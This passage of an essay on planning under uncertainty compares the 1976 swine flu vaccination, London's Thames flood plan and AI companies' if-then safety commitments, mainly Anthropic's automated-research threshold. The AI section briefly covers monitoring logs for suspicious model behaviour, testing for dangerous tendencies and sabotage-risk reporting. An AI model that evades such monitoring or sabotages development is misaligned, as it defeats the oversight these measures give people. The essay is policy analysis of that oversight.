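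If the government makes the vaccine but waits for a second outbreak before using it, some people will die whom vaccination in advance would have saved. The break-even probabilities depend on how many such deaths there are. These probabilities are for a pandemic like that of 1957.

| Share of the benefit lost by waiting | Break-even for making vaccine and waiting | Break-even for injecting in advance instead of waiting |
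|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.9% | 10% |
| A quarter | 1.1% | 4% |
| Half | 1.7% | 2% |

In every row, making the vaccine is worthwhile even for an adviser who thought the chance of a pandemic was only 2%. The case for injecting it in advance is much less clear, unless waiting would lose about half the benefit. If waiting would lose a quarter, an adviser who put the chance at 20% should have wanted to start injecting as soon as possible, and one who put it at 2% should have wanted to wait, but both should have voted to buy the eggs needed to make the vaccine. The advisers in the Cabinet Room may have disagreed in this way even though their show of hands was unanimous.

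Fear of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic strengthens the case for early injection. If a pandemic were that deadly and waiting lost a quarter of the benefit, the break-even probability would be about 0.6%. That is still well inside the range of 0.04% to 4%, so it doesn't settle whether to inject early either.

### Alexander's question

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health and one of CDC's advisers, wanted to separate making the vaccine from giving it to people. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into people's bodies, especially when vaccinating 200 million people. According to a New York Times reporter who attended the March meeting, Alexander asked what point the disease and the preparations would have to reach for the government to stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead. He got no answer. He asked so mildly that other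 members remembered little of the exchange except that it had something to do with "stockpiling".

Neustadt and Fineberg think that word trivialised Alexander's point. He was asking the government to say in advance what evidence would change its course, and what it would do then. He gave his own answer in a letter to Sencer that spring. The government should make the vaccine and plan how to deliver it, but hold off on vaccinating if there was no significant new outbreak by September. If swine flu did reappear, in America or in the southern hemisphere, he would drop his objection. Alexander was not among the experts Ford met.

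His question mattered because the odds were likely to change before anyone could have an injection. Suppose that a pandemic on its way for the winter had an 80% chance of showing itself somewhere by the end of September. An adviser who started at 20% and then saw nothing should have lowered that to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%

and an adviser who started at 2% should have gone down to about 0.4%. With a quarter of the benefit lost by waiting, nearly all of that new range is below the break-even probability for injecting in advance. The 80% is a guess, and history gives some support to both sides. Sencer and Millar note that in 1918 an outbreak at an army base in April came months before the flu became widespread in late summer. A quiet June in 1976 was therefore weak reassurance, but a repeat of 1918 would probably have shown itself before October.

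CDC's staff had a serious argument against storing the vaccine until an outbreak began. People need about two weeks after an injection to become immune, and air travel could carry flu across the country in that time. Most vaccination programmes took two or three months to complete, while a pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two. A colleague also warned Sencer how it would look if people died and it came out that the government had made the vaccine and put it in the refrigerator.

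By June Sabin had changed sides and was arguing for a more active stockpile, with trained volunteers ready to vaccinate a whole area within a day or two. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have carried out the vaccinations in six weeks to two months. The programme's actual speed casts doubt on this. In the best week that Neustadt and Fineberg report, it reached 6.4 million people, and at that rate vaccinating half the country would have taken almost 17 weeks. But hardly anyone was frightened that week, and fear might have increased turnout. When a single case of swine flu turned up in Missouri in November, New York City, New Jersey and Connecticut reported more people coming for vaccination.

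The best policy therefore depended on how fast America could vaccinate people in an emergency. Neustadt and Fineberg found only one piece of written staff work on stockpiling, a short CDC study that assumed a six-day week and newly recruited workers. That was far too little for a programme of this size. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller had suggested asking a Pentagon logistics officer how to vaccinate the country in two to four weeks, but nobody followed this up.

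Other governments had the same evidence and committed to less. Britain set up a small stockpile and a programme for high-risk groups, and Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating half the population. Most countries lacked the money or the factories to copy the American plan, so their restraint is only modest evidence that the plan was a mistake.

### What went wrong

Ford's programme was in trouble by June. Trials showed that one dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers, and the manufacturers had not planned to make enough vaccine for two doses. Then insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine. Congress agreed in August that the government would take on the risk of lawsuits, after a mysterious illness killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. For a few days people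 had feared that the illness was swine flu, but it was a new disease, Legionnaires' disease.

Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart disease, died shortly after getting the vaccine at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. Millar pointed out that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after an injection. He was right, but his explanation would have been more convincing if CDC had given it to the public in September.

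In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. This rare nerve disorder causes spreading paralysis and is occasionally fatal. More cases followed in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey, and a survey of neurologists suggested that vaccinated people had a higher risk of developing it. With no sign of a pandemic, the officials could not defend even a small risk, and they suspended the programme on 16 December.

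CDC's advisers estimated in January 1977 that the vaccine caused one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 to 200,000 people who received it, and the risk of death seemed to be about one in 2 million. For 40 million people, that means 200 to 400 extra cases and about 20 deaths. These early estimates, based on a few weeks of data, imply a death rate a quarter of the one allowed for in the table above, so the side effects were no worse than a cautious planner might have expected.

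### A bad outcome or a bad decision?

In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, announced that he would replace Sencer, and he commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's review. They found that the specialists had been overconfident in theories that had little evidence. Kilbourne, for instance, had written, based on three dates, that pandemics came every 11 years, but the gaps between the definite pandemics of the previous 250 years ranged from 10 to 49 years. They also criticised officials for deciding more than they had to in March, and for failing to set out their uncertainties in a way that would let them reconsider later.

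This last fault mattered because it left Ford with no grounds to change his mind over the summer. The only doubt he had expressed in public was whether a pandemic would come, and his advisers kept saying that it was possible and that the probability was unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer should have tied the start of vaccination to a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

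Sencer and Millar, writing when governments were worried about bird flu, defend the programme by arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They put its direct cost at $137 million, or less than $500 million in 2006 dollars, against the "inestimable but astronomical" cost of a pandemic. They also argue that if swine flu had spread, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Both points are sound, and the calculation above supports them as reasons to act. But they compare the programme with doing nothing, while Alexander and Sabin wanted to make the vaccine and hold it ready. On whether to vaccinate or stockpile, Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating because of Fort Dix "is worthy of serious question and debate".

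Their memory is not always reliable. They write that CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that someone on Mathews's staff brought it up. But Sencer's own memo, as Neustadt and Fineberg quote it, gives the 1918 death toll in the second item of its list of facts.

The fact that no pandemic came is poor evidence against the decision. An adviser who put the chance of a pandemic at 20% would still have expected none four times out of five. Buying fire insurance isn't a mistake just because the house never burns. Hindsight is also a problem for the review, which was written after the outcome was known, but Alexander had made its central criticism in March and Sabin in June, when nobody knew whether a pandemic would come.

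It is more useful to ask how the programme would have done if the flu had come. Speed was its whole justification, but it would have been too late for a pandemic like the one that inspired it. The deadly wave of 1918 began in August, and in 1976 nobody had received an injection by then. By mid-December the programme had reached about 19% of the population and almost no children. If a pandemic like that of 1957 had struck at that point, the vaccine would have saved about 9,200 lives instead of 24,500, though fear would presumably have brought more people to the clinics.

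Some of the delay was foreseeable. In January, before anyone had identified the virus at Fort Dix, CDC proposed a law to compensate people harmed by vaccines. According to Sencer and Millar, the proposal came back with a handwritten note saying "This is not a problem." The head of CDC's monitoring system expected some neurological side effects, probably including Guillain-Barré syndrome, but nobody planned what to do if a few cases appeared and the flu did not. Officials can fairly blame bad luck for the exact side effect and the deaths in Pittsburgh, but not for their failure to plan for there being no pandemic, which nearly all their advisers thought was the most likely outcome.

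### Did the false alarm cost public trust?

*The Swine Flu Affair* only partly supports the usual lesson of 1976, that false alarms damage credibility. The publisher's summary refers to "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities", but the review itself is more careful. It found that doctors, journalists and politicians in and around Washington overwhelmingly remembered the programme as a fiasco or worse. A television science reporter told the reviewers that CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists regarded as above suspicion. The effect on the general public seemed small, and might even have been good, since millions of people had heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but Neustadt and Fineberg wrote that "nobody has good information" on this effect.

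The figures from 1976 are ambiguous. In August, 53% of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated, and that share gradually fell after the deaths in Pittsburgh. Yet the number vaccinated each week rose from 2.4 million at the time of the deaths to 6.4 million a month later, before falling again in December. More than half of the unvaccinated New Yorkers polled in November said they thought the vaccine was unnecessary. That was a sensible view of a disease nobody was catching, and people could hold it without distrusting the government.

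A different strain of swine flu did cause a pandemic in 2009. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, found that public perceptions of the 2009 vaccine's safety and desirability did not match the government's messages, even though officials had carefully studied the lessons of 1976. This doesn't show that the 1976 campaign was to blame, because people had other reasons to trust or distrust their government after the 33 years in between.

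The verdict depends heavily on the size of this effect. Suppose a false alarm leads to another 500 deaths in later years, because people ignore a warning that turns out to be true. If waiting would lose a quarter of the benefit, the break-even probability for injecting in advance then rises from 4% to 11%. With 100 deaths it rises only to about 6%, and we can't tell from the evidence of 1976 which case is more realistic. Ord fears that people will stop listening to those who warned of imminent upheaval from AI, but the size of that effect is also unknown. The swine flu programme suggests that journalists and officials remember a false alarm, but it is much weaker evidence about everyone else.

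## The Thames flood plan: finding actions that work whether the danger comes early or late

The officials who planned the 1976 vaccination never decided what evidence would make them start or stop. The engineers who planned London's flood defences three decades later also didn't know when the danger would come, but they wrote down in advance what they would measure and how they would respond to the results.

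A storm in the North Sea can flood London by driving extra water up the Thames at high tide. The Thames Barrier, a line of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, shuts out these surges. Together with about 330 km of walls and embankments, it protects 1.4 million people. The barrier opened in the early 1980s and was designed to last until 2030. It can probably last longer, but it protects London less well as the sea rises, and eventually the city will need a stronger barrier or a new one. Nobody knows when, because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. If the government builds too early, it spends billions decades before it has to, perhaps on a barrier of the wrong height, but if it builds too late, a surge could flood the capital before the new barrier is finished.

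### Counting back from the point of failure

The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, started a project called Thames Estuary 2100 in 2002. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, explain how the planners worked. (Tim Reeder was at the agency, so this is partly an insider's account.)

The Thames planners started by asking how much the water would have to rise before each defence failed, whereas planners usually start with a climate forecast and design for the most likely outcome. At one level the walls and embankments reach their limit. At another the barrier can no longer stop a 1-in-1,000-year surge, and at a higher one no modification would make it adequate. At 5 metres it would be difficult to protect London in its current form, and people might have to abandon parts of it.

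They asked how far the water might rise only after that. Their most likely figure for 2100 was 90 cm. They knew the climate models of the time left out important processes, so they also used a deliberately pessimistic figure of 4.2 metres. They then looked for packages of measures that would cover the whole range. Improving the existing barrier would be enough for a rise of up to about 2.3 metres, while 4.2 metres would require a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships. Most of the early steps were the same in every package, so London could start on one and switch to another later.

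For each measure, the planners took the level at which London would need it and subtracted the rise they expected during the years it would take to build. The result is the decision point, the level at which work has to start:

decision point = level of failure − rate of rise × lead time

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a barrier fails when the sea is 50 cm higher than today, and that replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, it will rise 15 cm during the work, so the work has to start when the sea has risen 35 cm, 70 years from now. At 12 mm a year, the work has to start at 14 cm, less than 12 years from now. If the sea rises by more than 17 mm a year, it is already too late to replace the barrier before it fails.

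The planners could therefore leave the choice of barrier open and state what conditions would force them to choose. They expected to decide in about 2050, and until then the agency would repair and raise the existing walls. Later research cut the pessimistic figure from 4.2 to 2.7 metres, but the near-term recommendations did not change, which is good evidence that the early steps didn't depend on the forecast.

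The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people living on the floodplain. It checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten (Environment Agency, 2023).

### Which dates moved

The Environment Agency published the plan in 2012. Its first review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. The second review found that the rise was accelerating. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reports that the sea could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 in the higher of the official climate scenarios.

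The full update came in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes.

| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what will replace or improve the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it working | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream date moved because the gates close so often. Higher walls in central London would let the agency leave the barrier open during more high tides. Brand and Haigh explain that closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave engineers enough time for maintenance. The designers had expected two or three a year. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* counts four closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s, and 50 in the stormy winter of 2013–14 alone.

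The date for choosing the new barrier moved for a different reason. On its latest projections, the agency still expected to need the barrier working by 2070, but it now wanted 30 years between the decision and the opening instead of 20, to leave time for planning and approval. It also raised the time for planning the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Much of what the agency learned in its first decade was about how long planning and building take, and it could have learned some of that earlier. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) points out that the existing barrier and its associated defences took 30 years to plan and build after the 1953 flood.

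In August 2026 even the 2070 date came into question. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected. The barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. If it does take that long, construction would have to start by 2030 to finish by 2060, and would have had to start by 2020 to finish by 2050.

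The officials said only that London "may" need the barrier by then, and the agency's published deadline is still 2070. Ivan Haigh, quoted in *Before the flood*, is fairly confident that the old barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency forecasts surges better, raises the walls in London, and stops closing the gates to relieve floods coming down the river. But the last step would increase the flood risk in parts of west London. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, also reports doubts within the agency about whether it can raise the upstream walls at all, given how many landowners it would have to deal with.

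The agency's monitoring showed that closures were increasing, but the warning may have come less than 30 years before the barrier fails. The barrier may wear out before the sea gets too high for it, and a plan that tracked only sea level would have missed this.

### Cheap steps that keep the choice open

A no-regret measure is worth its cost in every scenario. Reeder and Ranger cite early warning systems, which help however the climate changes. They also apply the term to extending the life of London's existing defences, though they admit this can mean costly repairs to old structures. "Low-regret" would be more accurate for those repairs, and for most measures called no-regret.

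Securing land is a good example of a low-regret measure. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that until the agency chooses an option, it needs the right to the land for all of them. In December 2025 it published maps of two areas where a new barrier might go, of 4 and 7 square kilometres. London will use at most one of these sites, so some of the effort will be wasted. But if developers built houses on both sites, the agency could recover those options only at great expense.

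According to the same page, the wall heights the agency must reach will not change even if the deadlines do. A landowner who is already rebuilding a river wall can therefore build it to the right height now, without predicting when the sea will rise enough to need it.

Planners elsewhere have copied the approach, which they call adaptation pathways. New York and the Netherlands were early users. Planners find the points at which the present system fails, list what could be done at each, arrange these measures into routes, and work backwards to find when to choose between them. Reeder and Ranger call the method scenario neutral because the decisions don't require anyone to say how likely each scenario is. That slightly overstates its neutrality, since the Thames planners still compared the costs of the routes under the most likely rate of rise and had to decide that 4.2 metres was a high enough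 upper bound.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, which the RAND Corporation developed, uses much more computing. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in the 2003 RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts start with a proposed plan and list the uncertainties that could affect it. They then simulate the plan thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions, without saying which combinations are likely.

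Next, the analysts look for what the runs in which the plan did badly have in common. For example, a flood plan might fail only when the sea rises by more than 12 mm a year and construction also takes more than 25 years. They change the plan to deal with such cases and test it again. The people in charge can then see what each version costs and when it still fails.

They then have to judge whether one particular combination is likely enough to be worth paying to guard against, but they don't have to agree on a whole distribution of sea levels. The weakness is that a computer can only search possibilities that somebody put into the simulation.

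### The regret table

A much simpler method needs only a table. Suppose the government can build a new barrier now, prepare for one and monitor the sea, or wait and do nothing. The costs below are made up and include flood damage.

| Plan | Cost if the rise is fast | Cost if it is slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
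| Prepare and monitor | 11 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A plan's regret in each scenario is its cost minus the lowest cost in that scenario, which is 10 if the rise is fast and 0 if it is slow. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, at 3, although it isn't the cheapest plan in either scenario.

The rule's disregard for probabilities matters less here than usual, because preparing also does well on average. If p is the probability of a fast rise, building costs 10, waiting costs 40p, and preparing costs

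11p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 8p

Preparing is cheaper than waiting when p is above 3/32 (about 9%) and cheaper than building when p is below 7/8 (about 88%). An engineer who thinks a fast rise is 15% likely and one who thinks it is 80% likely should therefore both prepare. If building and waiting were the only options, the break-even probability would be 25%, so the first engineer would wait and the second would build. Adding a third option can therefore do more to settle a disagreement about what to do than better forecasts would.

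The third option has to be a distinct action, not a mixture of the other two. Half building and half waiting would cost 25 if the rise is fast and 5 if it is slow, which is more than preparing costs in either case. The researcher who split her time between sprinting and slow building got only an average of this kind. Preparing is better than an average because a small payment now makes it possible to build later, and the government makes the large payment only if it turns out to need the barrier.

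### When watching and waiting fails

Preparation has to be cheap. In the table it costs 3, and building the barrier later costs another 8. If preparation cost 6, preparing would be the best plan only for probabilities between 19% and 50%. If it cost 8, preparing would never be the best plan, and people would again have to argue about whether the probability was above 25%.

The warning also has to come before the lead time runs out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the signs of a fast rise come too late. When they do, the government pays 3 for preparation and loses 40 in the flood, a total of 43. The average cost of preparing in the fast scenario then goes up from 11 to 27, and preparing is the best plan only if the probability of a fast rise is between 19% and 29%. If the chance of a late warning is above 62.5%, preparing is never the best plan. The officials' new dates raise the practical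 question of whether the warning for the Thames would come in time.

Someone also has to act when the warning comes. The agency promised a strategy by 2025 for closing the gap between government funds and the projected costs, including how to pay for a new barrier, but according to Rosanes it was still exploring its options in August 2026. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* reports that the plan's advisers have asked the environment secretary for a long-term funding solution and for the plan to have legal force in planning decisions. Postponing the expensive part of a plan leaves it to a future government, which may have other priorities.

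The answer also depends on which scenarios are in the table. If we add a third scenario, in which the rise is fast and the warning comes too late, building now costs 10, preparing costs 43 and waiting costs 40. The largest regrets become 10, 33 and 30. Building immediately is now the best choice under the rule of smallest maximum regret, and it would be even if the new scenario had a one in a million chance of happening. Somebody who wants a particular answer can usually get it by adding or removing a scenario. It is therefore safer to check a recommendation against rough probabilities too, and to be suspicious of it if it depends on a single far-fetched scenario.

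### How far the method carries over to AI

Sea level is easier to watch than AI progress. The record for Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, goes back to 1950, and hardly anyone disputes what it measures. Even if the sea rose three times as fast as it did in 1999–2014, it would take 30 years to rise 40 cm. By contrast, a year of METR's data couldn't distinguish the old trend in AI progress from one twice as fast. Engineers can also calculate roughly when water will come over a wall, but nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to automate AI research.

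Data on AI are also less open than tide data, which anyone can look up. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence that METR found most informative. London's plans don't affect how fast the sea rises, but AI companies and foreign governments react to policies, as China may have done by making more of its own chips. A government that acts on a warning about AI may therefore change what it is trying to forecast.

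Preparing for AI is easier than flood planning in some ways. New evidence about AI comes every few months, whereas the Thames planners review theirs every five years. Many useful preparations for AI also have short lead times and cost very little next to a £20 billion barrier. A ministry can draft an emergency plan in a few months, and a student can apply for a leave of absence in an afternoon. The Thames agency has to commit decades ahead, so it needs far more warning.

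Preparing for sea-level rise is also unlikely to be wasted. The Environment Agency expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120, whichever option it picks by 2040, so if the sea rises slowly, the agency will mostly just have prepared early. Some preparations for AI would be useful on almost any timeline, but others might be wasted because nobody ever builds the kind of AI they were meant for.

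Lead time matters most in deciding which AI preparations can wait. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the decision to create a regulator that takes three years to set up is already overdue, as is the decision to build a barrier needed in 2050. If it arrives in 2035, the government still has several years to decide. A government that can't tell which date is right has good reason to start the cheap preparations with long lead times now, such as training inspectors, and can leave those that take a few weeks until the evidence is clearer.

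## AI rules that wait for a trigger: company thresholds and government scenarios

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes quickly but good evidence about its risks comes slowly. Governments that act on weak evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, and a new AI regulator might spend a decade enforcing them. Governments that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

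If-then commitments are meant to avoid the dilemma by settling the response before the evidence arrives. A company might promise that if its model can help an undergraduate make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until strong safeguards are in place. Someone who thinks this capability is decades away has little reason to object, because they expect the promise to restrict nobody until then.

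The first commitments were vague and had little research behind them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended them anyway, because doing the research properly first could easily take decades. He wanted companies to develop safety rules as they develop software, by trying a rough version, noticing what goes wrong and revising it.

### How reliable a trigger has to be

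Suppose strict safeguards cost 4 whether or not anyone needs them, and a dangerous capability does 40 of damage if it arrives without them. A company can impose the safeguards now or wait for a trigger. If the capability never arrives, the trigger still goes off by mistake one time in ten. If it goes off too late, society suffers the damage and then pays for the safeguards as well. With p as the chance that the capability arrives and t as the chance that the trigger goes off in time, waiting costs on average

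p × (44 − 40t) + (1 − p) × 0.4

Acting now costs 4. When p is 10%, waiting costs less if the trigger works at least 19% of the time. That threshold rises to 73% when p is 25%, and to 91% when p is 50%.

A sceptic can therefore accept a fairly poor trigger, while someone who expects the capability soon should insist on safeguards now unless the trigger is excellent. A better trigger makes the disagreement about timelines matter less, though if-then commitments don't remove it.

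### Anthropic's line for automated research

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was in force when METR studied the company this autumn, has a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic reaches it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", which means at least doubling in speed.

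Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year's improvements in computing power and algorithms are together worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The baseline is also demanding, because it includes the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is otherwise easy to meet. Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, and automation only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it. The trend must also look likely to bring further acceleration.

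In August Anthropic reported that it had not reached this threshold, because progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, says that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers. That figure is below two, but the difference is too small to measure.

METR's study came out on 5 November. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold looked as if it "has already been crossed". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions the day the study came out. According to ETV Bharat, he left the question of the threshold to a report he promised for the coming weeks.

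Anthropic answered it sooner, in documents for its stock-market listing. In the 2 November version, it warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold but that none of its current models had, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In the 10 November version, it told them to treat the threshold as already met, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Rodriguez adds that the company based this on the current pace of progress and what it expected from its next models.

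So the company and Cotra agree, but Toby Ord is less sure about the test scores. He points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that without the jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. He may be right about the past year, but the threshold also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects.

### What was supposed to happen next

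Anthropic's policy has two lists of measures for this threshold. The company says it will do the things on the first list whatever its competitors do:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
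- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish reports on all this, with at least one independent reviewer.

The second list is for the whole industry and is much harder to meet. Developers would need a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. They would need similar arguments about their own employees, including the chief executive, and about the AI's own goals. Anthropic recommends these measures but doesn't promise to take them alone.

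It does promise to delay development if necessary in one situation, when it has or will soon have a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That is hard to show when rivals are close behind, so the promise does not require a pause in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

When Rodriguez finished her episode, the main visible result of Anthropic crossing the threshold was its announcement that it had done so, and the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications. It had launched the security projects on the first list by April. METR staff now have "employee-like" access to Anthropic, but McCandlish described the plan for resident evaluators as part of a separate commitment.

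Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so the next is due by February and should bring at least one further result. If that report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important evidence, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic must ask for public comments within 30 days. These steps would tell outsiders more about the company's reasoning but wouldn't stop the company from doing anything.

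### How the policy changed before the line was reached

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to define each new safety level before it reaches the one below |
| March 2025 | It splits the research threshold in two: AI that can do all entry-level research work, and AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the policy and separates its own plans from its advice to the industry |
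| April 2026 | It specifies that "double" refers to the progress of AI, not to the productivity of researchers |
| November 2026 | It treats the threshold as met and considers another update |

The February rewrite mattered most. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, had a section on restricting both the release and further development of models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as all or nothing, requiring Anthropic to halt a model's training once it passed a set level of capability unless the company was certain the model was safe.

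Two weeks before it replaced this system of thresholds, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower of the two research thresholds. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

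Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic may well be right that one company's pause would have achieved little, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when it made the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reads the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and asks how far Anthropic benefited from people who had relied on the promise.

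The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that Anthropic was always able to revise the policy. Earlier versions said the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people thought, as the essay more or less concedes.

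GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Some revisions are sensible. The first policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic once finished three days late because its staff wanted better results. It then extended the interval to six months. Karnofsky had suggested judging companies partly by how often they revise their rules. Anthropic does well by that standard, with nine versions in under three years, but the number of versions doesn't show whether a company is learning or loosening its rules.

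The change to the word "double" shows how hard this can be to judge. Anthropic called it a clarification that didn't significantly affect the substance. Under the reading it rejected, AI would have crossed the line as soon as it doubled researchers' productivity, which is easier than doubling the pace of progress. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported from Mythos that spring is right, that reading would have put the company over the line about seven months before it said so. If Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 is right, it wouldn't have. The reading Anthropic chose is probably the better measure of danger, but Anthropic was interpreting a rule that applied to itself.

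In a smaller case in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had released its first model under its third safety level without fully defining the fourth, despite promising in 2023 to do so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level, but the original promise also covered tests to give early warning of those capabilities.

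Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. A better rule would let the company tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after several months' notice. This would sometimes keep a bad threshold in place for too long, but that seems acceptable because outsiders could object while the old threshold still applied.

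### Measuring late and in private

In 1976, the adviser Russell Alexander asked what evidence would stop the swine flu vaccinations and got no answer. Anthropic did say in advance what evidence it would act on, but it chose evidence that is very hard to measure.

METR's best estimate of the acceleration in test scores was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether the true figure is above two. A company could wait until the whole interval was above two. If the interval kept the same proportions, the best estimate would by then be

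2 × 1.9 / 1.5 ≈ 2.5

Or the company could act as soon as the interval included two, when the best estimate would be

2 × 1.9 / 2.8 ≈ 1.4

The burden of proof can therefore move the threshold from 1.4 to 2.5, a bigger difference than that between Ord's estimate of 1.4 and METR's of 1.9. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be that progress has doubled. Acting late could be much worse than acting early, so the lower figure seems more sensible for starting the cheaper safeguards, while a higher one might be right for a pause.

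Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, about 13 months after the test scores began to rise faster, around October 2025. Not all of that gap counts as lateness, since a new trend takes time to recognise and METR thinks other causes played a large role at first. But if progress was running at 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic made progress in those months that would previously have taken about two years. It also warned investors that it had not always noticed acceleration immediately and might fail to notice it in time in future.

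Most of the evidence is also secret. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Mother Jones reports that one of the study's co-authors declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and METR says anyone in that position would now have to withdraw from the work. METR had acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this suggests that METR got the answer wrong, and its finding was hardly convenient for Anthropic, but if governments relied on a trigger, the evaluators would need to be more independent of the companies they assess.

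The clearest public statement about the threshold came in a document for investors. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, whereas Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary. Securities law may have done more than the policy to get a prompt answer in this case.

A trigger inside one company is also weak evidence about the others. In November, OpenAI published richer data than METR could, and on a similar measure it found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Either the two companies are moving at different speeds, or at least one of the measures is poor. A government that wanted a single trigger for the industry would have to find out which explanation is right.

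### Britain's five scenarios

Governments can also prepare without naming a trigger. In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* for government officials. Its scenarios combine six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI's abilities in 2030 | What happens |
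|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little disruption, and security measures contain most harms |
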